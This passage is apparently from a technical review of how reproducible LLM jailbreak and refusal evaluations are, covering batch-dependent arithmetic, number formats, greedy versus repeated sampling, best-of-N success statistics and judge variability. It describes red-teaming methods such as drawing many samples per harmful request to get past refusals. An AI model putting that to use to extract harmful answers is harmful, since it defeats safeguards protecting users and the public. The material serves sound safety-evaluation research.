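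In a speed test on Qwen-3-8B with one graphics card, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with a version that had improved attention. These figures date from September 2025, and the post describes the code as unoptimised. Someone testing a few hundred prompts would wait only a little longer with the improved version, though its 60% slowdown would be expensive for a company that serves millions of people.

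### Different cards and number formats

Two laboratories can get different text even if both use batch-invariant kernels. Thinking Machines notes that a different graphics card or PyTorch version can change the result, even if each setup gives the same result on every run.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of such changes. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 setups, covering every combination of two card types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two card counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They repeated the experiment in three number formats. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH500 (500 problems) and the AIME'24 competition (30 problems).

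| Model | MATH500: bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 | AIME'24: bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |

FP32 nearly removes the variation, and FP16 reduces it in most cases. The large numbers come from the two DeepSeek models, which write long chains of reasoning (up to 32,768 tokens) before they answer, giving many more chances for a near-tie. AIME'24 also exaggerates the instability, because one problem is worth 3.3 points. The ordinary chat models are a better guide to a typical jailbreak test, and their scores varied by 1 to 2 points. Because these figures pool all 12 setups, they don't show how much of the variation came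 from the cards and how much from the batch size.

Du and colleagues kept the card fixed and changed only the number format. Across six models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, 49% to 100% of prompts gave different text in bfloat16 and FP16. Qwen2.5-7B's outputs differed at the first token on every prompt. Software often converts a downloaded model to another format automatically, so two testers can run the same file in different formats without realising it.

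Totals can hide these differences. On 100 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 in bfloat16 and 28 in FP16, but 19 results changed: 9 problems were right only in bfloat16 and 10 only in FP16. On Llama-3.2-3B with its proper chat template, only 2% of results changed. None of these results are refusals, but totals in a jailbreak test could hide changes in the same way. A study that compares two defences prompt by prompt should run both in the same format, or it may credit a defence with changes that come from rounding.

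Both teams propose fixes that need fewer resources than running everything in FP32. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. Du and colleagues recompute only the final scores in FP32, and only when the top two are within 0.001 of each other. On TinyLlama this raised agreement between the two formats from 41% to 63% on the mathematics problems and added less than 4% to the running time. Recomputing at every step raised agreement only to 60%, because it disturbed choices that had been safe. The selective method gave no benefit at batch sizes of eight or more. It is far from a full solution, and a tester with enough memory would do better with FP32, which gave complete agreement in their tests when both runs used it.

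### How often the refusal label changes

As in Larsen's test, most changes in wording do not change the refusal label. Zhang and colleagues, whose study paired harmful requests with harmless ones, reran greedy tests on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using one H200 card and a batch size of eight. Only 12% to 58% of the answers were byte-identical on the rerun, but just 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal labels flipped.

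They attribute the changes to the composition of the batches but did not run an experiment to isolate that cause. It is plausible even though the batch size stayed at eight, because software commonly pads short prompts to the length of the longest one in the batch. Changing the other prompts in a batch may therefore change the shape of the input to the kernels. The judge, a hosted model, may also have caused some of the flipped verdicts.

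The paper's main measure is the "harm gap", the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. The paper is inconsistent about how far this gap moves between runs. One passage in the supplement gives the largest movement across a repeat as 0.010, but the main text and another passage in the supplement give a range of 0.01 to 0.06 over four to eight repeats per model. The first figure may cover fewer runs, but the passage doesn't state this.

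The flip rates favour the larger figure. Each comparison uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, so a flip rate of 4.3% means about nine changed verdicts, each of which moves the gap by 0.01. If the flips go in random directions, two runs will typically differ by about

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{8.6} \approx 0.03$$

and the highest and lowest of eight runs will lie further apart than that. The passage with the smaller figure also says that 13% of the answers changed text in that case. This would leave 87% identical, well outside the range of 12% to 58% that it gives just before. It is safer to treat any difference in harm gap below 0.06 as possible rerun noise.

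Rerunning the same test can change one to four verdicts in 100. Most of the paper's main results are much larger than that, but one of its smaller results, the fall from 99 to 94 refusals across training stages, looks less secure. That fall was already not statistically significant.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, deliberately varied the batching in four studies, all with greedy decoding. The first study tested three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 32. It compared safety prompts (harmful requests, jailbreak-style prompts and questions that probe for bias) with ordinary questions about knowledge, reasoning and facts. Under automatic scoring, 0.51% of the labels for safety prompts changed with the batching, compared with 0.14% for ordinary questions. Batching therefore appeared to affect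 refusals more than other behaviour.

A reviewer then read 63 of the apparent flips and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the rest were scorer errors, for example when a model had refused both times in different words. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%. That is close to the uncorrected rate for capability labels, so refusals may have seemed more sensitive mostly because of scorer errors. Only one person did the review, so the corrected rate is uncertain.

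The second study extended the test to 15 models and found that safety labels generally did not flip more often than capability labels (the ratio was 0.94). Flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way, so the changes were not consistently dangerous. The type of safety training did not predict which models were fragile, but with only 15 models the study could have missed a moderate link.

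How often a model's text changed at all was the best predictor of its safety flip rate, with a correlation of 0.91. Text changes are convenient for screening because checking whether two files are identical needs no judge. The correlation may be partly artificial, because this study relied on automatic pattern matching. A scorer that misclassifies rephrased refusals will record more flips for any model that rephrases more often.

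The third study tested whether it matters *which* other requests share the batch. It used continuous batching, in which a server adds new requests as others finish. The study found no overall effect, though it could detect only changes of 4.7 points or more. Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 went towards unsafe answers, the opposite of the overall direction in the 15-model study. This deserves a larger follow-up, particularly because Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

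The fourth study is the most informative about the cause. Kadadekar took 55 cases from the first study whose labels had flipped and reran them on an H100 card with vLLM, a program for running models. With the ordinary kernels, 25 texts changed and 22 labels flipped. With vLLM's batch-invariant setting, no texts or labels changed. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused those 22 flips. The other 33 flips did not recur even with the ordinary kernels, so a flip on one setup may not occur on another. Because Kadadekar chose only cases that had flipped before, the 22 out of 55 can't be used to estimate how common flips are.

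*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, also by Kadadekar, tested speculative decoding, another routine change to how software runs a model. A small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together, which is faster than producing them one at a time. Under greedy decoding with strict checking, the main model accepts only the tokens it would have chosen itself, so the answer would stay the same if the arithmetic were exact. But only 2,592 of 2,859 answers (90.7%) were byte-identical with and without the draft model. Of the 267 that changed, 10 received a different safety label, or 0.35% of all comparisons.

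The paper then trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. On its own, this model refused 2% of harmful test requests, compared with 93% for the original draft model. Using it as the draft left all 4,006 of the main model's outputs byte-identical. So under greedy decoding, the changes come from rounding in the checking step, not from the draft model's values.

Far more text changed when the same study switched from FP16 to bfloat16. According to the abstract, 36% to 53% of the output changed, but according to the results section, 36% to 53% stayed *identical*. The results section is probably right, because it gives a separate figure for each pair of models and labels it an identity rate. That would mean 47% to 64% of answers changed.

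Safety scores moved by at most 2.7 points after this switch. The paper reports that every score passed a test of equivalence within 3 points, which is hard to accept for the largest shift. A 2.7-point difference would pass only if its standard error were below about 0.2 points, but the paper elsewhere gives 7 to 8 points as the smallest difference that individual comparisons can detect. The data show no clear change in safety, which is a weaker finding than equivalence.

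At these rates, rerunning a 100-prompt test or changing its batching will usually change between zero and four labels. That is less than the margin of up to 10 points from the choice of prompts. These changes won't erase a large gap between two models, but they may erase a gap of two or three points or overturn a claim that a particular prompt breaks a model.

### Settings to fix and report

Another tester needs to know more than "temperature 0" to reproduce a result, because the following settings can all change the text of a greedy answer. Most of the examples come from the settings that Kadadekar and Zhang and colleagues report.

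| Setting | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact checkpoint, and any compression of the weights | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, uncompressed |
| Input | Chat template and system prompt | Template supplied with the model, no system prompt |
| Decoding | Greedy setting and maximum answer length | Sampling off, 512 new tokens |
| Number format | Format of the weights and of the arithmetic | FP16 weights, FP32 arithmetic |
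| Hardware | Type and number of graphics cards | One H100 with 80 GB |
| Software | Version of every program that affects the arithmetic | vLLM 0.19.1, PyTorch 2.10.0, Triton 3.6.0 |
| Batching | Batch size, and which prompts run together | One prompt at a time |
| Speed options | Batch-invariant kernels, attention method, speculative decoding | Batch-invariant kernels on, no draft model |

People who run a small model themselves can control all of these. The simplest precaution is to send one prompt at a time, which keeps the batch size at 1 and requires no special kernels. If that is too slow, batch-invariant kernels allow larger batches without changing the answers. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run. FP32 uses four bytes per parameter, so the weights take up 12 GB for a 3-billion-parameter model and 32 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model, which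 will not always fit on one card. LayerCast roughly halves the memory needed for the weights. A tester who uses a hosted model controls neither the batch size nor the hardware and should expect some answers to change.

Kadadekar instead recommends testing refusals at the batch size and with the kernels that the deployed system will use. This can conflict with repeatability. A test that runs one prompt at a time may repeat perfectly and still miss refusals that occasionally flip on a busy server. A fixed setup is suited to comparing models or defences, but anyone about to deploy one also needs a second run under realistic load.

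Testers can also save the probabilities of the top two tokens at each step, which the model computes anyway. Fu and colleagues suggest that these could show, from a single run, how sensitive an answer is to rounding. In a jailbreak test, prompts with a near-tie in the first few words of the answer would be the most likely to get a different label on another machine.

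## The case for drawing many answers per prompt

A language model assigns probability to a huge number of possible answers, and greedy decoding returns only one of them. Users usually get sampled answers and can ask again if they dislike the first. The main objection to greedy-only testing is that it can record a refusal for a prompt that would soon produce a harmful answer in ordinary use.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, list greedy-only decoding among the flaws of current safety tests, along with small datasets and unreliable judges. They describe it as the most common setup in jailbreak research, convenient but unlike the way real chatbots generate answers. They cite earlier work in which models that looked safe under greedy decoding gave harmful answers a significant fraction of the time under sampling. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate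 a danger, because a jailbreak prompt that works under it may fail for many users who get sampled answers. Beyer and colleagues recommend drawing several answers per prompt under realistic settings and judging each one separately.

Small open-weight models are especially exposed to repeated requests, because no hosting company would notice someone sending the same harmful request 50 times.

### At least one harmful answer in k draws

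Suppose that each sampled answer to a certain prompt has probability *p* of being harmful. Then each answer is harmless with probability 1 − *p*. If the draws are independent, all *k* answers are harmless with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$P(\text{at least one harmful answer in } k \text{ draws}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model answers a prompt harmfully in 4% of random draws and refuses in the other 96%, greedy decoding may well record a refusal. But the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 independent draws is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%.

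| Chance per draw | 5 draws | 10 draws | 50 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 4% | 18% | 34% | 87% | 98% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Independence is a good assumption when someone runs a model locally and starts each draw in a new conversation with new random numbers. It fails if the software reuses the same random seed or returns a stored copy of an earlier answer, because the 50 answers are then copies of one answer. It also fails if the user asks again within the same conversation, because the earlier refusal becomes part of the prompt and can change *p* in either direction. Attacks that rewrite the prompt after each refusal change *p* too, as Nguyen and colleagues point out.

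Answers from hosted models may not be independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats each answer as an independent trial but warns that shared server conditions or rate limits could make answers correlated, which would make the calculated margins of error too narrow. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which appears to describe the same project, checks that the answers were new and not copies. It found some failures at every temperature it tested on Gemma-3N-E4B-it, a small open-weight model.

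### Why the average rate is not enough

The formula applies to one prompt. A test has many prompts, and using their average *p* in the formula overstates the result unless every prompt has the same *p*.

Two models could both give harmful answers 4% of the time, averaged over 100 prompts. Model C might have a 4% chance on every prompt, while Model D always complies with four prompts and never with the other 96. After 50 draws per prompt, C would have given at least one harmful answer to about 87 prompts, and D to four.

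Real models probably lie between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the values of *p* follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of draws *N*, the share of prompts that have not yet produced a harmful answer is then approximately

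$$1-\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The exponent α controls how fast the unbroken share shrinks. A small α means that many prompts have a *p* very close to zero, and more draws on those prompts achieve little. With an average of 4% and 50 draws, α = 1 gives an ASR of about 68%, and α = 0.1 gives about 28%.

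*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found a curve of roughly this shape. The measured jailbreak rate rose with the number of answers, but much of the rise came between a small and a moderate number. A tester who can't draw 50 answers per prompt can therefore still learn a good deal from five or ten.

It also helps to save the number of harmful answers for each prompt. If *c* of *k* saved answers are harmful, the chance that a random selection of *j* of them includes at least one is

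$$1-\binom{k-c}{j}\Big/\binom{k}{j}$$

If 2 of 50 answers to a prompt are harmful, the estimated chance of getting at least one harmful answer in ten draws is 36%. Readers can use such estimates to compare the study with one that used fewer draws.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing a one-answer ASR with a many-attempt ASR is like running a clinical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The two numbers measure different things, so larger samples would not make the comparison valid.

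They give two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the quantities behind the two rates must be worth comparing. Comparing one answer per request with the best of 392 usually fails this condition. The second is measurement validity, which can fail even when the first holds, for example if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's.

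The main example is a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. One method scored 0.89 with 392 answers per request (eight under each of 49 decoding settings), and the other scored 0.31 with one answer per request. If each answer to a request had a 1% chance of success, 392 answers would include at least one success with probability 0.98. The gap of 0.58 therefore doesn't show which method is more effective per attempt.

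Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under every decoding setting to separate the effect of the settings from that of repetition. On the 13B model, the average success rate of a single answer stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 answers rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests but raised its probability on many others from almost zero to slightly higher. These small increases barely change the average, but over 49 draws they make at least one success much more likely. The single-answer rate rose more clearly on the 7B model, so the flat average does not hold for every model.

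This result weakens one common form of the objection. Studies often compare one greedy answer with the worst of many sampled answers and attribute the whole gap to greedy decoding, but much of it may come from the number of attempts. A fairer test would compare the greedy answer's score with the average score of the sampled answers, which can be higher or lower.

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured a baseline for attacks that use many attempts. They sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak and drew 50 answers to each at temperature 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 attempts, reported 88% for its best method on this model and less than 60% for most others. Its own baseline was 31%, but that used only one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that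 new attacks scored on many attempts should have to beat repeated sampling of the plain request.

The recommendation is sound, but the 83% is a poor estimate of danger. The two studies used different judges. Temperature 2.0 is far above any default in this report and tends to produce incoherent text. Many of the 160 requests also weren't clearly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break the policy they were modelled on.

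### How judge errors add up

Each extra draw gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless answer by mistake. If this happens with probability *f*, independently on each draw, a prompt that never produces a harmful answer still counts as broken after *k* draws with probability $1-(1-f)^k$. For 50 draws, that is 39% if *f* = 1% and over 99% at the JailbreakBench judge's false-positive rate of 11.6%. A real judge tends to label similar refusals the same way, so its mistakes would probably cluster on some prompts, and fewer prompts would be wrongly counted as broken.

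Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B and drew 100 answers to each at temperature 0.8, Ollama's default. A judge that looked for refusal phrases scored the model at 100%, while a language model that read the content scored it at 50%. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and the first judge counted these as successes because they contained no refusal phrase. In the study's main benchmark, both judges had scored the same plain requests at 0% on this model. Repeated sampling therefore probably exposed some harmful answers, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge.

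*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) checked whether false positives could explain the entire gain from repeated sampling. Two people reviewed 400 answers that the automated judge had marked as harmful. These included cases in which the judge had flagged only one of the *k* answers, since these are the most likely to be mistakes. Correcting for the judge's errors lowered the success rates considerably in some settings, but repeated sampling still found many more harmful answers than greedy decoding.

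Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a many-attempt score account for the judge's false-positive rate and, where possible, read the flagged answers. Reading them need not take long, because one confirmed harmful answer is enough to count a prompt as broken.

### The broader argument against deterministic inference

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) extend the objection from safety testing to running language models in general. They criticize the Thinking Machines post on batch-invariant kernels, which treats varying output as a bug to fix. They argue that a language model represents a probability distribution, and that taking only one answer per prompt hides the model's uncertainty and some of its abilities and risks.

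Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means that the same prompt always gives the same output. Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies of different outputs stay the same across sets of runs. Semantic stability means that the wording may change but the meaning doesn't. They want developers to aim for the second and third kinds, though they accept that the first is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits.

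The conflict with Thinking Machines is smaller than the paper suggests. Batch-invariant kernels keep the model's probabilities the same between runs, but testers can still sample answers. A tester who uses these kernels and draws 50 answers with 50 recorded seeds can get the same 50 answers again on the same setup, and those answers also show how the model's responses vary.

The paper's evidence on abilities also doesn't separate the effect of decoding from the effect of more attempts. On a summarisation task with detailed instructions, Llama-3's success rate rose from 48% with greedy decoding to 64% with the best of eight sampled answers. The selection used the same scores that defined success, so any method would gain from eight attempts if its answers varied at all.

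Joshi and colleagues call a prompt a "concealed risk" if the greedy answer is safe but at least one of several sampled answers is harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, they report an attack success rate of 6% with greedy decoding and 32% with eight sampled answers, so greedy decoding misses 81% of the risk found with eight samples. For the much weaker Phi-2, the rates are 60% and 75%, so it misses only 20%. They conclude that greedy decoding misses the largest share of risk in the models that look safest under it.

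Several details suggest treating these numbers as an illustration. The paper describes the pattern as appearing "in our simulations". Its plots label the risk at *k* = 1 as greedy decoding, but a single random draw is harmful with probability *p*, while a greedy answer is either harmful or not. The paper also states that 32 draws are enough for a sharply concentrated estimate of *p*. However, its bound on the chance of an error larger than ε is $2\exp(-2k\varepsilon^2)$, which is above 1 for *k* = 32 and ε = 0.1 and so rules nothing out. The formula for *k* draws is correct regardless of where the data came from, but it can't be used to work out how many real prompts carry a concealed risk.

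### What a clean run of samples can prove

Sampling can also miss harmful answers. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues argue that no finite number of samples can establish that a model is safe, and give the example of a prompt whose harmful answer appears at sample 1,431. Even with only two options for each token, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens, far more than anyone could sample.

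If *k* independent draws produce no harmful answers, the 95% upper limit on *p*, the probability of a harmful answer, is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^k = 0.05$ gives approximately 3/*k*. After 50 harmless answers, *p* could still be almost 6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless answers to the same prompt.

Whether that limit is low enough depends on how many people will use the model. At *p* = 0.1%, a million such requests would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. Greedy decoding gives no comparable limit, since it produces the same refusal whether *p* is zero or 30%.

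### Costs, temperature and the toolbox that offers both

Drawing 50 answers per prompt takes 50 times as much generation and judging as a single greedy run, but the effect on a test's total computation depends on whether the test has to search for jailbreak prompts. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one popular automated attack needs 256,000 forward passes per request for this search, where a forward pass is one computation of the next token's probabilities. Fifty answers of 500 tokens would add 25,000 passes, or about a tenth. A test that uses ready-made prompts needs no search, so its computation rises about fiftyfold, though this may still be practical for a small model. At the speed that Thinking Machines measured for an 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary kernels, generating 5,000 answers of about 100 tokens would take just over two minutes. A free graphics card would be slower,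 and judging 5,000 answers with a large model may cost more than generating them.

A stronger reply is that more prompts are often a better use of the same effort. If a tester draws *K* answers to each of *n* prompts, the variance of the average score in Miller's formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{nK}$$

With the total number of answers *nK* fixed, increasing the number of prompts *n* reduces the error from differences between prompts and leaves the error from sampling unchanged. In Miller's example, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the sampling variance is 1/6. With 1,000 answers in total, one answer to each of 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 1.6 points, while fifty answers to each of 20 prompts give 6.6 points. For estimating an average rate, repeated draws make sense only when the tester has run out of suitable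 prompts. That happens often, since most jailbreak datasets contain just 100 to 500 prompts, according to Beyer and colleagues. However, directly measuring the chance of a harmful answer in many tries requires repeated draws.

Sampled results also depend on choices that greedy decoding avoids. A many-attempt score means little without its *k* and temperature, and the effect of temperature is hard to predict. In Larsen's data, full compliance was least common at the highest temperature. The obvious choice for estimating risk is the setting that people will use, which is often the default of the model or the program that runs it.

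*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox from Beyer's research group, supports both methods. For repeatable runs, it fixes a fault in how common software batches prompts of different lengths. With Llama 3.1 8B and 256-token answers, the toolbox's output matched that of prompts run one at a time in 71% of cases, compared with 19% for the standard software. Running one prompt at a time is therefore still safer when the text must be identical. The toolbox also saves every setting and the exact tokens sent to the model, because some chat templates insert the current date, which changes the prompt each day.

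The toolbox can draw many answers to each prompt to measure how a model's answers are distributed. It records the computing effort used to find a jailbreak prompt separately from the effort used to draw answers, so a method that searches for a long time and samples once can be compared with one that searches briefly and samples many times. According to the paper's own comparison, HarmBench and three other frameworks did not offer distributional evaluation.

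Nguyen and colleagues call deterministic decoding informative "as a control" but don't want safety assessments to rest on it alone. Their position suggests using greedy decoding to compare models and defences, and sampling to estimate risk. This works only if comparisons made with greedy decoding are accurate.

### Whether the two methods rank models and defences alike

In principle, greedy decoding and repeated sampling can rank two models in opposite orders. Greedy decoding would score model C, which has a 4% chance of giving a harmful answer on each prompt, at about 0% and model D at 4%, so C looks safer. With 50 draws per prompt, C scores 87% and D scores 4%, so D looks safer.

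Test results for defences can be misleading in the same way. In the table below, every prompt has the same chance of a harmful answer, and greedy decoding returns the more likely label.

| Setup | Greedy ASR | Average sampled ASR | At least one harmful answer in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| Defence A | 0% | 30% | 97% |
| Defence B | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |

Greedy decoding makes both defences look perfect, but someone who tries ten times will nearly always get past defence A. Real prompts vary, so the effect would be less extreme in a real test. It is most likely to matter for a defence that makes refusal only slightly more probable than compliance.

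The limited evidence from actual tests is mixed. *PoisonForge* gives the clearest sign of agreement. Its rankings were nearly identical, and each of the four types of poisoning shifted by less than 1 point on average. But planted behaviours may not resemble refusals, and the comparison used sampled answers at one setting, not many draws per prompt. The table in *Stochastic CHAOS* also supports agreement, which is awkward for the paper's argument. All seven models are in the same order under greedy decoding and with eight draws, although the gap between the best and worst falls from 57 points to 47. If the numbers are simulated, they show only that the two orders can match.

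Broadwater tested about 90 prompts, first with three answers each at temperature 0 and then with more answers at temperatures up to 0.8. Models with similar scores in the first test had substantially different failure rates in the second. But the study counts any answer that isn't a coherent, safe response as a failure, including gibberish, so a model that becomes incoherent at higher temperatures would look less safe even if it never helped with a harmful request. Finding a difference between models that had looked tied is also weaker evidence that the tests disagree than finding that each test clearly favours a different model.

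Nguyen and colleagues did find that two attack methods switched rank on Vicuna-7B. One method led by 32 points when it could generate up to 25 answers per request and the other only one, but trailed by 50 points when both were limited to five. They also changed how the first method searched, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change. The result is a warning against comparing methods with unequal numbers of attempts, but it doesn't test greedy decoding, because every run used sampling.

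Larsen's flip rates give another reason for caution. Llama 3.1 8B had the second-lowest rate of the four models at temperature 0 and the highest at temperature 1.0. A flip is not the same as a harmful answer, but a model whose labels change more often has more chances to produce one. (The next section covers work by Monteuuis and colleagues on the target model's temperature and rankings.)

On this evidence, greedy decoding is probably good enough to find large differences between models, such as 10% versus 60%. It is less reliable for ranking models that all score near zero, or for showing that a defence will withstand repeated requests.

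An experiment could settle the question by running at least ten small models, with and without several defences, on the same few hundred jailbreak prompts. Each prompt would get one greedy answer and at least 50 sampled answers at the model's usual temperature. One judge, checked against human labels for every model, would score every answer. The researchers would rank the models and defences by greedy ASR, by average sampled ASR, and by the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 5, 10 and 50 draws. Resampling the prompts would show which reversals in rank between these measures are larger than chance would produce. Ten undefended models and 200 prompts would need 102,000 answers, only about 1.5 times the 70,080 that Larsen collected, and each defence would add another 102,000.

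Larsen's data could give a first indication, since they include both greedy and sampled answers to every request. They contain no jailbreak prompts, but someone could reanalyse them without running a model.

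## Other sources of disagreement: judges, compressed weights and training runs

Two teams can publish different attack success rates for identical model answers, because their judges may differ on which answers count as harmful. They can also get different answers from what they call the same model, if one team compressed the weights or trained its own copy. Greedy decoding of the target model does not remove any of these differences.

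### Ten verdicts on one answer

Many judges are language models, so their verdicts on the same answer can vary unless they too decode greedily. Larsen's judge, which probably sampled its verdicts, gave different labels to some identical answers.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, measured how much this can change an ASR. They ran four published attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The judges were two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text. Each judge gave up to ten verdicts, and a prompt counted as a success only if every verdict was "harmful".

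With the judge at temperature 0, the ASR was the same after ten verdicts as after one in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. This is expected, because a judge with no randomness should repeat its verdict on the same text, and it doesn't show that the verdicts are right. When the judge ran at temperature 1.0 and all ten verdicts had to agree, the ASR was 15 to 54 points lower, with the largest drop from 86% to 32%.

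Much of that drop comes from the strict rule. If every answer flagged at temperature 0 had a 91% chance of being judged harmful on each verdict, the chance of ten "harmful" verdicts in a row would be about 39%, which is low enough to produce the drop. A single verdict would then have lowered the score only from 86% to about 78%, and a majority vote of ten would have left it almost unchanged. If the judge instead always flagged some of these answers and had a 50% chance of flagging each of the others, a single verdict would lower the score to about 59%. The paper's introduction gives the 54 points as the effect on single-verdict scores, and in the opposite direction, but the results section reports it for ten verdicts. The size of the effect on an ordinary study, which takes one verdict per answer, is therefore unclear. Studies can avoid the problem by running the judge at temperature 0 and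 reporting that setting.

Monteuuis and colleagues also varied the target model's temperature, which is relevant to whether greedy decoding and sampling rank models and attacks in the same order. Raising it from 0 to 1.0 changed the ASR by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction, and no combination changed rank. They conclude that papers need not report the target's temperature.

There are too few data to support that conclusion. The main text describes an evaluation set of ten prompts, each attacked with five random seeds, so each ASR is based on 50 runs. An appendix gives 1,000 prompts, but the prompts are a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests. The scores also fit the smaller number, since 86% and 32% are 43 and 16 out of 50. With only ten prompts, the choice of prompts creates a margin of error of about 30 points either way when the ASR is near 50%. The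 result is mild evidence that temperature doesn't reverse large gaps between attacks, but it can't show that close rankings would hold. A shift of 18 points is bigger than many of the differences that papers report between models.

### New instructions or a new judge

Even at temperature 0, a judge's verdicts can change when its instructions change. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, at temperature 0, label six large models' stored answers to the 400 HarmBench requests under 12 versions of its instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm. The judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the version. Versions that differed only in surface wording gave results up to 20.1 percentage points apart.

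It is hard to tell which words matter. Some of the strictest versions addressed the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" and some of the more lenient ones as a "senior AI safety evaluator", but the matching versions without a persona showed much the same pattern.

The harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions on copyright requests, but by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they probably caused most of the overall variation. They were also the requests on which Llama's labels were least stable in Larsen's test. Dropping them or reporting them separately should give a much steadier score.

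The rewording changed the middle of the ranking but not the extremes. DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under every version. GLM-5 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (15.0% against 16.8%) and less safe under another (21.1% against 18.7%). Xinran Zhang had no human labels, so could not determine which version is most accurate.

Judges can agree closely on some tasks. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how well models recognise physical risks to robots and people, had three judge models score the same stored answers. No model's score differed by more than 1.5 points between judges. The judges worked from reference answers and criteria for each field, which may explain the agreement. It may also be easier to mark whether an answer recognises a hazard than to decide whether a half-refusal is harmful.

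The stored answers in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, the study of guardrails, come closer to a jailbreak test. Four judges gave them clearly different ASRs. The judges disagreed most over answers that reproduced the structure of an attack but left out the harmful content. The paper warns against comparing its ASRs with those from other judges, but argues that its own comparisons are unaffected because the same judge scored both sides of each one.

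Using the same judge on both sides helps if it makes the same mistakes on both, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that its mistakes may differ. Suppose two models have a true success rate of 20%, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from each. If it wrongly flags 5% of the first model's harmless answers and 15% of the second's, the expected scores are 22% and 30%, an 8-point gap that comes entirely from the judge. They cite evidence that this can happen in practice, including studies in which judges favoured text from their own model or wrongly flagged invented or confused answers as harmful.

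*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a compressed copy of itself, with the start of each reply forced. The compressed copy gave harmful replies more often under all three judges, but the size of the difference varied. It was 6.2 points with the main judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 11.0 points with Llama Guard, and 19.4 points with Kaya's own labels, which had a wide 95% interval of 6 to 33.

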